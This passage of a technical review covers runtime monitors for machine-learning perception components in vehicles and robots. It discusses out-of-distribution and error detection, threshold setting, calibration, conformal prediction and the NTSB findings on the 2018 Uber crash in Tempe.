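Increasing γ made the warnings rarer and more often correct, but for the digits it also made the monitor miss more errors. The digit network was wrong on 1.19 per cent of all images, so the figures imply that the monitor caught about 69 per cent of the errors with γ = 0 but only 16 per cent with γ = 2. Most of the images the network misclassified produced patterns identical or similar to those of correctly classified training images.

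The monitor stores every pattern that the network produced for correctly classified training images, so, as Cheng and colleagues point out, a warning always means that the pattern is new. This guarantee makes the monitor easier to certify than one that gives only a statistical estimate, but it doesn't cover whether the network's answer is correct. Developers can also use frequent warnings as a sign that conditions have changed since training and that the network may need an update.

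### Why unfamiliarity is a weak guide to error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

$$D_f = \{\,x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\,\}$$

An input x is out of model scope when the network's answer f(x) differs from the correct answer Ω(x), and a perfect monitor rejects exactly these inputs. This definition is clear wherever the correct answer is known. Out-of-distribution inputs are harder to define, because someone has to decide how much an input must differ from the training data. In one example, making test images brighter in three steps reduced a network's accuracy from 94 per cent to 80, 55 and then 38 per cent. There is no obvious step at which the images stop belonging to the training distribution.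 *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a 2024 study of how to set thresholds for monitors, uses the definition based on errors partly to avoid this ambiguity.

Guérin and colleagues then tested how well unfamiliarity would predict errors if a monitor could detect it perfectly. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine unfamiliar test sets. Three of the nine contained new kinds of object, three contained images with altered brightness, added blur or coarser pixels, and three contained images with small changes designed to fool the network. They ran two networks on each pairing, which gave 54 tests. They knew which images came from the unfamiliar sets, so they could simulate a monitor that rejected all of those images and accepted the rest.

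For new kinds of object, this perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in at least half of the tests. It missed more in the tests with altered images and attacks, and it also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly. In the brightness example, rejecting every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

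The share of errors that a detector of new objects misses depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose 1 image in 100 shows a new kind of object, which the network is bound to get wrong, and the network also errs on 5 per cent of the other 99. A perfect detector of new objects would catch only about 17 per cent of all errors. A car that rarely meets unfamiliar conditions could therefore make most of its errors in familiar ones.

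The experiments also compared six real monitors, and their ranking depended on whether they were scored on catching errors or on detecting unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which records the range of internal activity during training, caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar images. Engineers who choose a monitor by its ability to detect unfamiliar images may therefore pick one that misses more errors.

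Leaving misclassified images out of the monitor's training data helped slightly. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and a monitor trained on all 50,000 learns to treat these failures as normal. Without such images, a version of Outside-the-Box caught an average of 77 per cent of errors, up from 75 per cent. About 68 per cent of its rejections were correct either way.

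Unfamiliarity is still useful as a sign that the accuracy measured in tests may no longer apply.

### Training a monitor on degraded images

Engineers can learn where a component fails by deliberately degrading its inputs and measuring the results. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* for a network that reads speed limit signs. The network was right on 98 per cent of 4,110 clear test images.

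They began by listing conditions that could impair the network and chose two effects, haze and blur. Haze mixes each pixel x with a fixed colour C:

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon C$$

At ε = 0, the image stays the same, and at ε = 1 it shows only the haze colour. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The researchers used five strengths of each effect, including zero, and after inspecting the images they lowered the upper limits to avoid unrealistic ones. Applying all 25 combinations to the test set gave 102,750 images.

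They then measured the sign reader's accuracy on each copy and labelled the whole copy accordingly:

| Accuracy on the copy | Response of the vehicle | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | drive normally | 15 |
| 40 to 70% | limit the top speed | 7 |
| below 40% | stop or hand over to a person | 3 |

Finally, they trained a second network to predict the label from the image alone, so that it can work during operation, when no correct answer is available. It predicted the right label for 92 per cent of test images, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that always output "drive normally".

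The test was easier than it looks because the researchers shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets, so different versions of the same original picture almost certainly appeared in both. The result shows that a network can recognise how hazy or blurred these pictures are, but it is weaker evidence for pictures of new signs and no evidence for other kinds of damage, such as a sign half covered by snow. Vardal and colleagues describe the study as an initial demonstration and say that real degradation is less uniform.

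Each label applies to a set of images, not to a single image. If the sign reader is right on 75 per cent of the images in a copy, every image in that copy is labelled "drive normally", including the quarter that it misreads. The monitor therefore estimates how reliable the component is in the current conditions. This estimate is enough to decide whether the car should slow down in fog, but not to detect a misread sign on a clear day.

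Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although reading a 30 km/h sign as 120 is usually more dangerous than reading 120 as 100. This method accounts for the consequences for the car through its thresholds, which engineers are supposed to derive from an analysis of the whole system. Vardal and colleagues warn that badly chosen thresholds could make the monitor miss high-risk outputs or raise so many false alarms that people ignore it or switch it off. They suggest requiring several high-risk images in a row before the monitor gives a warning, since one misread image may not change how the vehicle behaves.

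### Three monitors for finding a runway

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) assigns a separate monitor to each of three problems. One checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, usually by applying written rules to measurements from other sensors. An out-of-distribution monitor checks for inputs inside this domain but unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs of error in the network's internal activity or its output.

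Under this scheme, the activation patterns of Cheng and colleagues count as out-of-model-scope monitoring, although Schotschneider and colleagues list them as a way to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Dario and colleagues reason that unusual activity inside a network can come from a strange image or from an error in processing an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish these cases.

The term "out of model scope" has no settled meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to images for which the network's internal representation lacks the features that its predictions are known to rely on. A prediction made without those features is out of scope even if it is correct, whereas Guérin and colleagues count every correct prediction as in scope.

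Dario and colleagues tested their scheme on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The pictures came from LARD, a public collection of mostly synthetic images. The operational design domain was a cone of normal approaches, with the aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and its angles within set limits. The researchers discarded training images outside this domain, which left 7,868 of the 12,212. They trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of 5 other runways.

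The three monitors worked as follows:

| Monitor | What it checked | When it rejected an image |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | the aircraft's position and angles | a value lay outside the approach cone |
| Out of distribution | the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of variety in the pixels) and number of edges | a value was extreme compared with the training images |
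| Out of model scope | values in the network's last layer before the output | the values lay outside ranges recorded for correct detections |

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The researchers counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or predicted an outline whose overlap with the true outline was less than 70 per cent of their combined area. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

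For each combination of monitors, Dario and colleagues reported three shares of all images. The safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and a monitor rejected. The residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitors accepted. The availability cost is the share that the network got right but a monitor rejected. The last column below is calculated from these figures.

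| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Design domain and distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Design domain and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
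| Distribution and model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors rejected nearly half of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the safety gain of each combination is close to the sum of the separate gains. But the three monitors also rejected 41 per cent of all images, and the error rate among the accepted images fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. Two monitors that rejected images at random would also remove errors, and their gains would nearly add up if they rejected different images.

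The model scope monitor, which looked inside the network, did better than random rejection. About 38 per cent of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 22 per cent for the design domain monitor and 21 per cent for the distribution monitor, both barely above the network's overall error rate. Adding the distribution monitor to the other two raised the share of images rejected from 28 to 41 per cent without making the accepted ones more reliable. The most useful pair on these images was therefore design domain and model scope. The design domain monitor is also meant to keep the aircraft within the conditions for which engineers designed the system.

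In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the same images with five effects at three strengths each, which gave 33,180 pictures. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the design domain monitor could not detect the change. The table shows the weakest and strongest versions, again as shares of all images:

| Effect | Wrong without a monitor | Distribution: errors accepted | Distribution: correct outputs rejected | Model scope: errors accepted | Model scope: correct outputs rejected |
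|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, weak | 28.1% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 21.5% | 8.5% |
| Brightness, strong | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 9.8% |
| Defocus blur, weak | 24.6% | 17.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 8.2% |
| Defocus blur, strong | 61.6% | 0% | 38.4% | 48.6% | 15.4% |
| Fog, weak | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, weak | 27.2% | 22.0% | 14.4% | 22.3% | 9.2% |
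| Frosted blur, strong | 40.7% | 12.4% | 43.3% | 32.4% | 10.4% |
| Noise, weak | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Noise, strong | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

Here the distribution monitor caught far more errors than the model scope monitor. With strong noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of the images, and the model scope monitor caught only about one error in 17. The model scope monitor takes its readings from the same network that the noise has disrupted. Dario and colleagues give this as the reason for filtering out obviously unusual images first.

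The distribution monitor's best results in the table, where it accepted no errors, came from rejecting all or almost all of the images. With weak noise, it therefore discarded correct outputs on 68 per cent of the images. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. With frosted blur of medium strength, the network was wrong on 39 per cent of the images, but the monitor rejected only about 19 per cent, the same share as for clean images. This blur evidently changed the four measured properties too little for the monitor to detect it.

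Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems. The monitors were deliberately simple, so better ones may perform better. Their measures also count every wrong output as dangerous, whether the aircraft is three miles from the runway or about to touch down.

### Searching for a component's hazard boundary

For some components, nobody can tell whether a single output is wrong. Stocco and colleagues give the example of a car in a right-angled bend, where one steering angle may suit 60 mph and half that angle may suit 30 mph. They therefore define misbehaviour by what happens to the car, which may depend on a series of slightly inaccurate outputs.

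Sharifi's thesis is about finding the combinations of situation and component behaviour that put the system in danger. The component's hazard boundary separates these from the safe combinations. The method, MLCSHE (Machine Learning Component Safety Hazard Envelope), searches for this boundary in simulation.

Sharifi applied the method to the obstacle detector in Pylot, an open-source driving system, using the CARLA simulator. In each simulation, the search replaced the detector's output with an invented one containing up to two obstacles. Eleven values specified each obstacle's type, the times at which it appeared and disappeared, and its position and size in the image at those times. Each obstacle moved in a straight line between its two positions, because choosing each position separately had produced erratic movements. Seven more values described the situation, including the road, the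 weather, the time of day and the number of pedestrians, which brought each combination to 29 values.

A simulation counted as unsafe if the car came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front at any time. Similar simulations could end differently, partly because pedestrians in CARLA move at random, so the boundary could not be a sharp line. Sharifi placed it where about 10 per cent of similar combinations are unsafe. The search gives each combination x a score, which is lower the closer the combination is to the boundary:

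$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\max(|U-p|,\ |L-p|)}{\max(p,\ 1-p)}$$

Here p is the chosen 10 per cent, and L and U are the lower and upper ends of a confidence interval for the share of unsafe results among similar combinations. If the interval runs from 5 to 15 per cent, the score is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. If it runs from 40 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.56. A combination with only a few similar simulations has a wide interval and therefore a high score, so it cannot count as close to the boundary.

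There are far too many combinations to try them all. MLCSHE keeps one population of situations and another of detector outputs, and tests members of each together. It then selects, mixes and changes the members that came closest to the boundary. Sharifi compared it with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves complete combinations. Each method had 1,300 simulations per run and ten runs. The table shows the average number of combinations found near the boundary that differed from one another by more than 20 per cent of the largest possible difference:

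| Score below | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

MLCSHE found two to three times as many as the genetic algorithm, except under the strictest limit, where it found none. One simulation took about five minutes, and the whole evaluation took more than 1,800 hours. It covered one driving system, one safety rule and city driving only.

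Because the search uses invented detector outputs, the results do not depend on a particular detector. Engineers can retrain the detector and still use the same boundary, whereas they would have to repeat the measurements of Vardal and colleagues. However, the search may waste simulations on outputs that no real detector would produce. A change to the software that plans the route or controls the brakes could also move the boundary, because the same detection error would have different consequences.

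The thesis does not turn this boundary into a monitor. The simulations had not recorded the second-by-second safety measurements that Sharifi's later monitoring method needed, and repeating them would have taken too many resources. The labels also apply to whole simulations, so they show that a combination brought the car too close to the vehicle in front, but not the last moment when braking would have prevented it.

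## Setting the threshold for switching

Most learned monitors output a danger score, and engineers have to choose the threshold above which the system switches to its fail-safe mode. Nair and colleagues chose 0.6 for their crash prediction network. A lower threshold catches more hazards but raises more false alarms, so the best value depends on how serious each kind of error is and how often danger occurs.

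### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that harm follows if the learned component stays in control, C_miss the cost of a missed hazard and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Assume for now that the fail-safe mode always prevents the harm. If the monitor accepts the situation, the expected cost is p·C_miss. If it rejects the situation, the expected cost is (1 − p)·C_false, because the intervention is a false alarm only when no harm would have followed. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

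$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 77 m. The car must brake now if the road is wet, but can wait until the gap is 50 m if it is dry. If the monitor cannot measure the road surface and a crash is judged 1,000 times as bad as braking too early, the monitor should brake unless the probability that the road is dry is at least 99.9 per cent.

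Under the same rule, a threshold also implies how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed hazard. If a threshold of 0.6 is read as a probability, it implies that a false alarm is 1.5 times as bad as a missed hazard. Yet Nair and colleagues write that classifying an unsafe state as safe is much worse than the reverse. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that a system will stay safe and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives in six scenarios. At that setting, it intervenes only when the estimated probability of harm exceeds 70 per cent, which implies that a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a missed hazard.

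Engineers who cannot agree on how bad each kind of error is sometimes choose how many misses to allow instead. *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) raises the penalty for misses until the classifier no longer labels any unsafe training sample as safe. With 5,792 labelled samples, this happened at a penalty of 6.92. The paper uses that value because higher penalties only made the monitor more restrictive. A classifier with no misses on its training samples can still miss new hazards.

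### False alarms when danger is rare

A third of the images in the crash prediction network's test set were unsafe. Unsafe frames are far rarer on a real road, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false. The ten-frame network had a recall of 0.74, so it rejected 2,220 of the 3,000 unsafe images. Its precision was 0.87, so it must also have rejected about 332 of the 6,000 safe ones, or 5.5 per cent. The table applies these rates to an hour of driving with ten checks per second, assuming that one frame in 10,000 is unsafe.

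| | Test set | One hour of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe frames | 3,000 | 3.6 |
| Unsafe frames rejected | 2,220 | 2.7 |
| Safe frames | 6,000 | 35,996 |
| Safe frames rejected | 332 | 1,990 |
| Alarms that are real | 87% | about 1 in 750 |

Both columns describe the same network. For half of its alarms on the road to be real, it would have to reject only about one safe frame in 13,500, instead of one in 18.

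The hourly figures depend on several assumptions. The one in 10,000 figure is illustrative, and ordinary road images may be easier or harder to classify than those in the test set. The calculation also treats the checks as independent, but consecutive frames look alike, so false alarms would probably cluster, and 2,000 rejected frames could mean far fewer than 2,000 separate interventions.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, build the frequency of inputs into the definition of error:

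$$\text{error} = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\}\, O_p(x)$$

The term in braces is 1 if the network's answer N(x) differs from the correct answer f(x), and 0 otherwise. The operational profile, O_p(x), is the probability of meeting input x in use. A test set with the wrong mix of inputs gives the wrong error rate, even if every label in it is correct.

A fixed penalty per frame is too simple for setting the threshold. If a miss counts as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a monitor is still slightly better than none when only one in 750 of its alarms is real, but a car that brakes hundreds of times an hour is useless. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an example of a car braking for an object that does not exist. The braking is moderate, at 1.46 m/s², but the error lasts for 24 frames and the disruption adds up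 to 17.5 m/s. Engineers should therefore estimate the harm from a whole false intervention, including the risk that another car hits theirs from behind.

### What a more cautious threshold costs

In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) measured the trade-off between the two errors in 2,000 simulated runs. A wheeled robot crossed a square arena with eight round obstacles, and a monitor predicted whether a failure would occur in the next five seconds. The penalty was 1 for straying more than 3 m from the direct path, 5 for coming within 0.8 m of an obstacle (a near miss) and 25 for a collision, though no collisions occurred.

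Ferzana made the monitor more cautious either by moving the threshold or by giving costly failures more weight in training. In the last two versions, the weight also depended on speed, distance to obstacles and sensor uncertainty. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a simple classifier:

| Version | Near misses predicted | Harmless samples rejected | Cost of missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
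| No failure costs | 85.1% | 14.3% | 1,940 |
| Threshold moved | 91.8% | 23.7% | 1,044 |
| Fixed cost weights | 98.5% | 33.3% | 313 |
| Weights adjusted to the situation | 99.5% | 40.4% | 160 |
| Stronger adjustment in risky situations | 99.8% | 49.9% | 82 |

The last version appears far better than the one with fixed weights, but it also rejects half of all harmless samples. When Ferzana set both to reject about 33 per cent, the two versions predicted 98.6 and 98.4 per cent of near misses, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from rejecting more samples.

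The last column leaves out the cost of false alarms, which we can estimate from the published figures. Each test round contained about 6,000 harmless samples. Compared with the version without failure costs, fixed weights saved 1,627 units and added about 1,140 false alarms, so the weights were worthwhile if each false alarm cost less than 1.4 units. But Ferzana had discarded about eight-ninths of the harmless samples to balance the data. With all of them included, fixed weights would add about 10,300 false alarms and be worthwhile only if each cost less than 0.16 units, about a thirtieth of the cost of a near miss.

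A better classifier helped more than a different threshold. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, predicted 99.8 per cent of near misses without using failure costs, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct on the balanced data. Moving the threshold to catch more near misses also causes more false alarms, but a classifier that better separates safe from unsafe cases can reduce both kinds of error.

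Of a further 600 runs with a less careful robot, 108 ended in a collision. Logistic regression with fixed weights recognised 96.6 per cent of the samples that preceded a collision and rejected 41 per cent of the harmless ones. The most cautious version recognised 98.4 per cent of the pre-collision samples but rejected 80 per cent of the harmless ones. Ferzana considers the fixed weights more practical for most uses.

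### Calibration

The cost rule requires a probability. A network's raw score cannot be used as one because, as Ferreira and colleagues warn, it can be high even when the answer is wrong. A score is calibrated if harm follows in 20 per cent of cases scored 0.2, and likewise for every other value. A simple way to calibrate a score is to group new labelled cases by score, find the share of each group in which harm followed, and replace the score with that share.

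The result is valid only for data with a similar share of dangerous cases. Suppose the crash prediction network's score were perfectly calibrated on its test set, where the odds of danger are 1 to 2. A score of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2, so the image has tripled the odds of danger. On a road where one frame in 10,000 is unsafe, the same image raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to about 3 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 0.0003.

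By the cost rule, a threshold of 0.0003 is right if a miss is weighted about 3,300 times as heavily as a false alarm. The 0.6 threshold, which seemed to weight false alarms more heavily than misses, would then be a cautious choice. For a cost ratio of 1,000, the correct threshold on the test-set score would be about 0.83. Nair and colleagues do not report whether their scores are calibrated, so the 0.6 threshold alone is not enough to judge how cautious their monitor is.

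Calibration is also hardest to check at the low probabilities that matter most. To show with 95 per cent confidence that harm follows in fewer than one case in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 independent cases without harm, and more if harm follows in even one.

### Thresholds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from recorded runs and does not require the score to be a probability. Suppose engineers record 99 harmless drives and note the monitor's highest score in each. They accept a false alarm in 10 per cent of harmless drives, so they set the threshold at the 90th smallest of the 99 values. The highest score in a new harmless drive is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 per cent.

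*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets a constant threshold for each robot task in this way. But a monitor's scores may rise and fall during a task even when nothing is wrong. *Foresight* (2026), which monitors robots that handle objects, therefore lets the threshold vary with time t:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat{q}\,\sigma_t$$

Here μ_t is the average score of the successful runs at time t, and σ_t measures how much scores usually deviate from that average. For each successful run, the engineers find the largest deviation above the average, in units of σ_t. They choose q̂ so that this largest deviation is below q̂ for the desired share of runs, such as 90 per cent.

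*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a similar threshold and guarantees that, if the runs are exchangeable, the probability of a false alarm at any time in a new successful run is at most α, the rate the engineers have chosen. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the runs is equally likely, so the new run could just as well have been one of the recorded ones. A threshold set using dry summer drives loses its guarantee in snow, and may lose it when engineers retrain the learned component.

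The guarantee does not limit missed hazards. A false alarm in one of ten hour-long drives corresponds to roughly one false alarm in 360,000 frames. To reach that rate, the crash prediction network would need a much higher threshold and would miss more than the 26 per cent of unsafe frames it misses now. Engineers could limit the share of crashes the monitor misses by applying the same method to runs that ended in a crash. But with n recorded runs, the lowest rate they can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one missed crash in 1,000 would require at least 999 recorded crashes.

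### Uncertainty as a second trigger

A second score, such as an estimate of the network's uncertainty, can make the monitor more cautious or less, depending on how engineers combine the two. Suppose a second trigger has the same error rates as the ten-frame network and the two make their errors independently:

| Fail-safe mode starts when | Unsafe frames caught | Safe frames rejected | False alarms per hour |
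|---|---|---|---|
| the first trigger fires | 74% | 5.5% | 1,990 |
| both triggers fire | 55% | 0.3% | 110 |
| either trigger fires | 93% | 10.8% | 3,870 |

Real triggers often react to the same unusual images, so the differences would usually be smaller.

The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) stops the robot only when two triggers agree, one that scores the robot's observations and one that scores its actions. An unfamiliar scene that the robot can handle therefore does not stop it. This monitor detected 91 per cent of failures. A more sensitive variant detected all of them but raised false alarms very often, so the paper rejects it.

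In rain, the ten-frame version of a crash prediction network gave more than half of the unsafe images a low danger score. Requiring both triggers would not help here, because an uncertainty estimate could catch these images only if it could trigger the fail-safe mode by itself. It might then do so for as long as the rain lasts, and braking to a stop would be an excessive response to rain alone.

### Graded thresholds

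A milder response is often enough when the danger is uncertain. Suppose a crash costs 1,000 units and unnecessary full braking costs 1. Slowing down costs only 0.1 and reduces the expected cost of a crash from 1,000p to 200p. The cheapest response then depends on the probability of harm:

| Probability of harm | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| below about 0.0001 | continue |
| about 0.0001 to 0.0045 | slow down |
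| above about 0.0045 | brake fully |

If full braking were the only response, the threshold would be a probability of 0.001. With slowing down as a second option, the monitor can act at about an eighth of that probability, and full braking starts only at more than four times it. However, engineers then have to estimate how much harm each response prevents, and the monitor has to distinguish probabilities that are all close to zero. Nair and colleagues suggest replacing the two labels "safe" and "unsafe" with finer ones, so that a monitor can choose an intervention to suit the situation.

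### Waiting for several alarms

A monitor can also wait for several alarms in a row before it switches. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), Vardal and colleagues require the score to exceed the threshold in three consecutive frames. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (2023), Kaakai and Raffi point out that a persistent error is more dangerous than a single one because it can combine with other faults. They propose checking the recent past as well as the present, but they tested only the check on the present, using 11,000 images of welds. That check caught at least 90 per cent of the degraded images, but between 21 and 32 per cent of its alarms were false.

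Waiting helps less if false alarms also persist. The table again uses the ten-frame network's false alarm rate and ten checks per second. The last column assumes that a false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of recurring in the next frame.

| Alarms required in a row | Extra distance at 20 m/s | False triggers per hour, independent errors | False triggers per hour, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
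| 1 | 0 m | 1,990 | 1,990 |
| 2 | 2 m | 110 | 1,590 |
| 3 | 4 m | 6 | 1,270 |

Waiting for three alarms in a row before switching removes nearly all false alarms caused by random flicker in the image. It removes fewer of those caused by a shadow on the road, because the shadow is probably still there in the next frame.

At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m during each extra 0.1 s of waiting. On a dry road, the line between safe and unsafe lies at 50 m. If the monitor first raises an alarm there and waits for two more alarms before switching, the car has only 36 m left to brake after the usual reaction delay. It hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2·5·36) ≈ 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. Engineers can avoid this by moving the line to 54 m, but the monitor will then raise additional false alarms between 50 and 54 m.

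Waiting for consecutive alarms also fails if the monitor misses a frame in between. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead counts the bad steps in a sliding window. The vehicle switches to a more conservative controller if the count has reached a set budget and the normal controller's solver cannot find a valid action.

Suppose a hazard lasts for five frames and the monitor has a 74 per cent chance of detecting it in each frame, independently of the others. A rule that requires three alarms in a row would trigger the switch in 62 per cent of such hazards, while a rule that requires any three alarms in the five frames would trigger it in 89 per cent. If errors are independent, the looser rule also raises false triggers from about 6 to 56 an hour.

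### The one-second delay in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, the car's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than the system allowed. It then held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced this delay, called "action suppression", because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

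The car's data show what happened:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 72 km/h | The classification changes between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and no predicted path crosses the car's |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | The system detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
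| 1.2 | 70 km/h | The system predicts a collision that it can no longer steer around, and action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Suppression ends, and the system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator starts to steer |

The car lost some speed before the impact because it was approaching a planned turn. During the one-second suppression, it travelled about 19 m. The operator, who was supposed to be the main safeguard in an emergency, had been looking down until about a second before the impact. The system gave her no alert when suppression began.

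The car did not brake hard partly because of the delay, but also because Uber had designed the system to use emergency braking only if it could prevent a collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the permitted braking could no longer prevent it. Without the delay, the same design would only have started the alert and the gradual slowdown a second earlier.

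If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 28 km/h instead of 63 km/h. But the system also limited how fast its braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, which was longer than the time left.

The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected, but concluded that the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo system braked 1.4 seconds before the impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed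 to below 16 km/h in the other three.

After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the suppression period while testing the effects, and then removed it. It also allowed emergency braking to lessen an impact and let braking build up four times as fast. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so the result may not apply at the speed of the Tempe crash.

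Uber also changed how the system predicts pedestrians' paths and stopped it from discarding an object's earlier positions whenever the object's classification changed. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. With that much warning, the car could have waited a second to confirm the hazard and still stopped in time.

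## What the fail-safe mode must achieve, and when to return from it

A monitor may detect danger early enough for hard braking but too late for a handover to a human driver. The last safe moment to switch therefore depends on what the fail-safe mode can do and how long it takes.

### The states from which a fail-safe mode succeeds

A fail-safe mode succeeds if it brings the system to a state where it can safely stay, within a set time and without causing harm on the way. The monitor has to switch to this mode while the system is still in a state from which the mode succeeds. In a Simplex design, these states make up the safe set C_S.

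The longer a mode takes to start, the fewer of the 24 states on the braking grid it succeeds from. If the car keeps its speed v for k steps before it brakes, it needs a gap of kv + v(v−1)/2:

| Steps before braking starts | Gap needed at speed 1 | At speed 2 | At speed 3 | States from which the mode succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 11 |

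With a delay of even one step, the monitor must keep the car below speed 3, because the grid has no gap larger than 5.

### Braking, pulling over, a simpler controller and handover

According to Ferreira and colleagues, most studies of monitors for learned components cover the alarm but not the response to it. The table compares four responses for a car travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road. It assumes that automatic responses start after 0.5 s and that a person needs 5 s to take over. Hard braking is 5 m/s² and gentle braking is 2.5 m/s².

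| Fail-safe mode | Time | Distance | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard to a stop | 4.5 s | 50 m | traffic follows closely |
| Brake gently and pull over | 8.5 s | 90 m | the roadside is not free, or someone is next to or under the car |
| Simpler controller slows the car to 10 m/s and drives on | 4.5 s | 70 m | the controller relies on the component that has failed |
| Hand over to a person, who brakes hard | 9 s | 140 m | the car needs a faster reaction |

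If the obstacle is 100 m ahead, it is too late to hand control to the driver, but hard braking can still stop the car in time. The car can combine the two by alerting the driver at 140 m and braking by itself at 50 m if the driver has not reacted. In the Tempe crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a handover.

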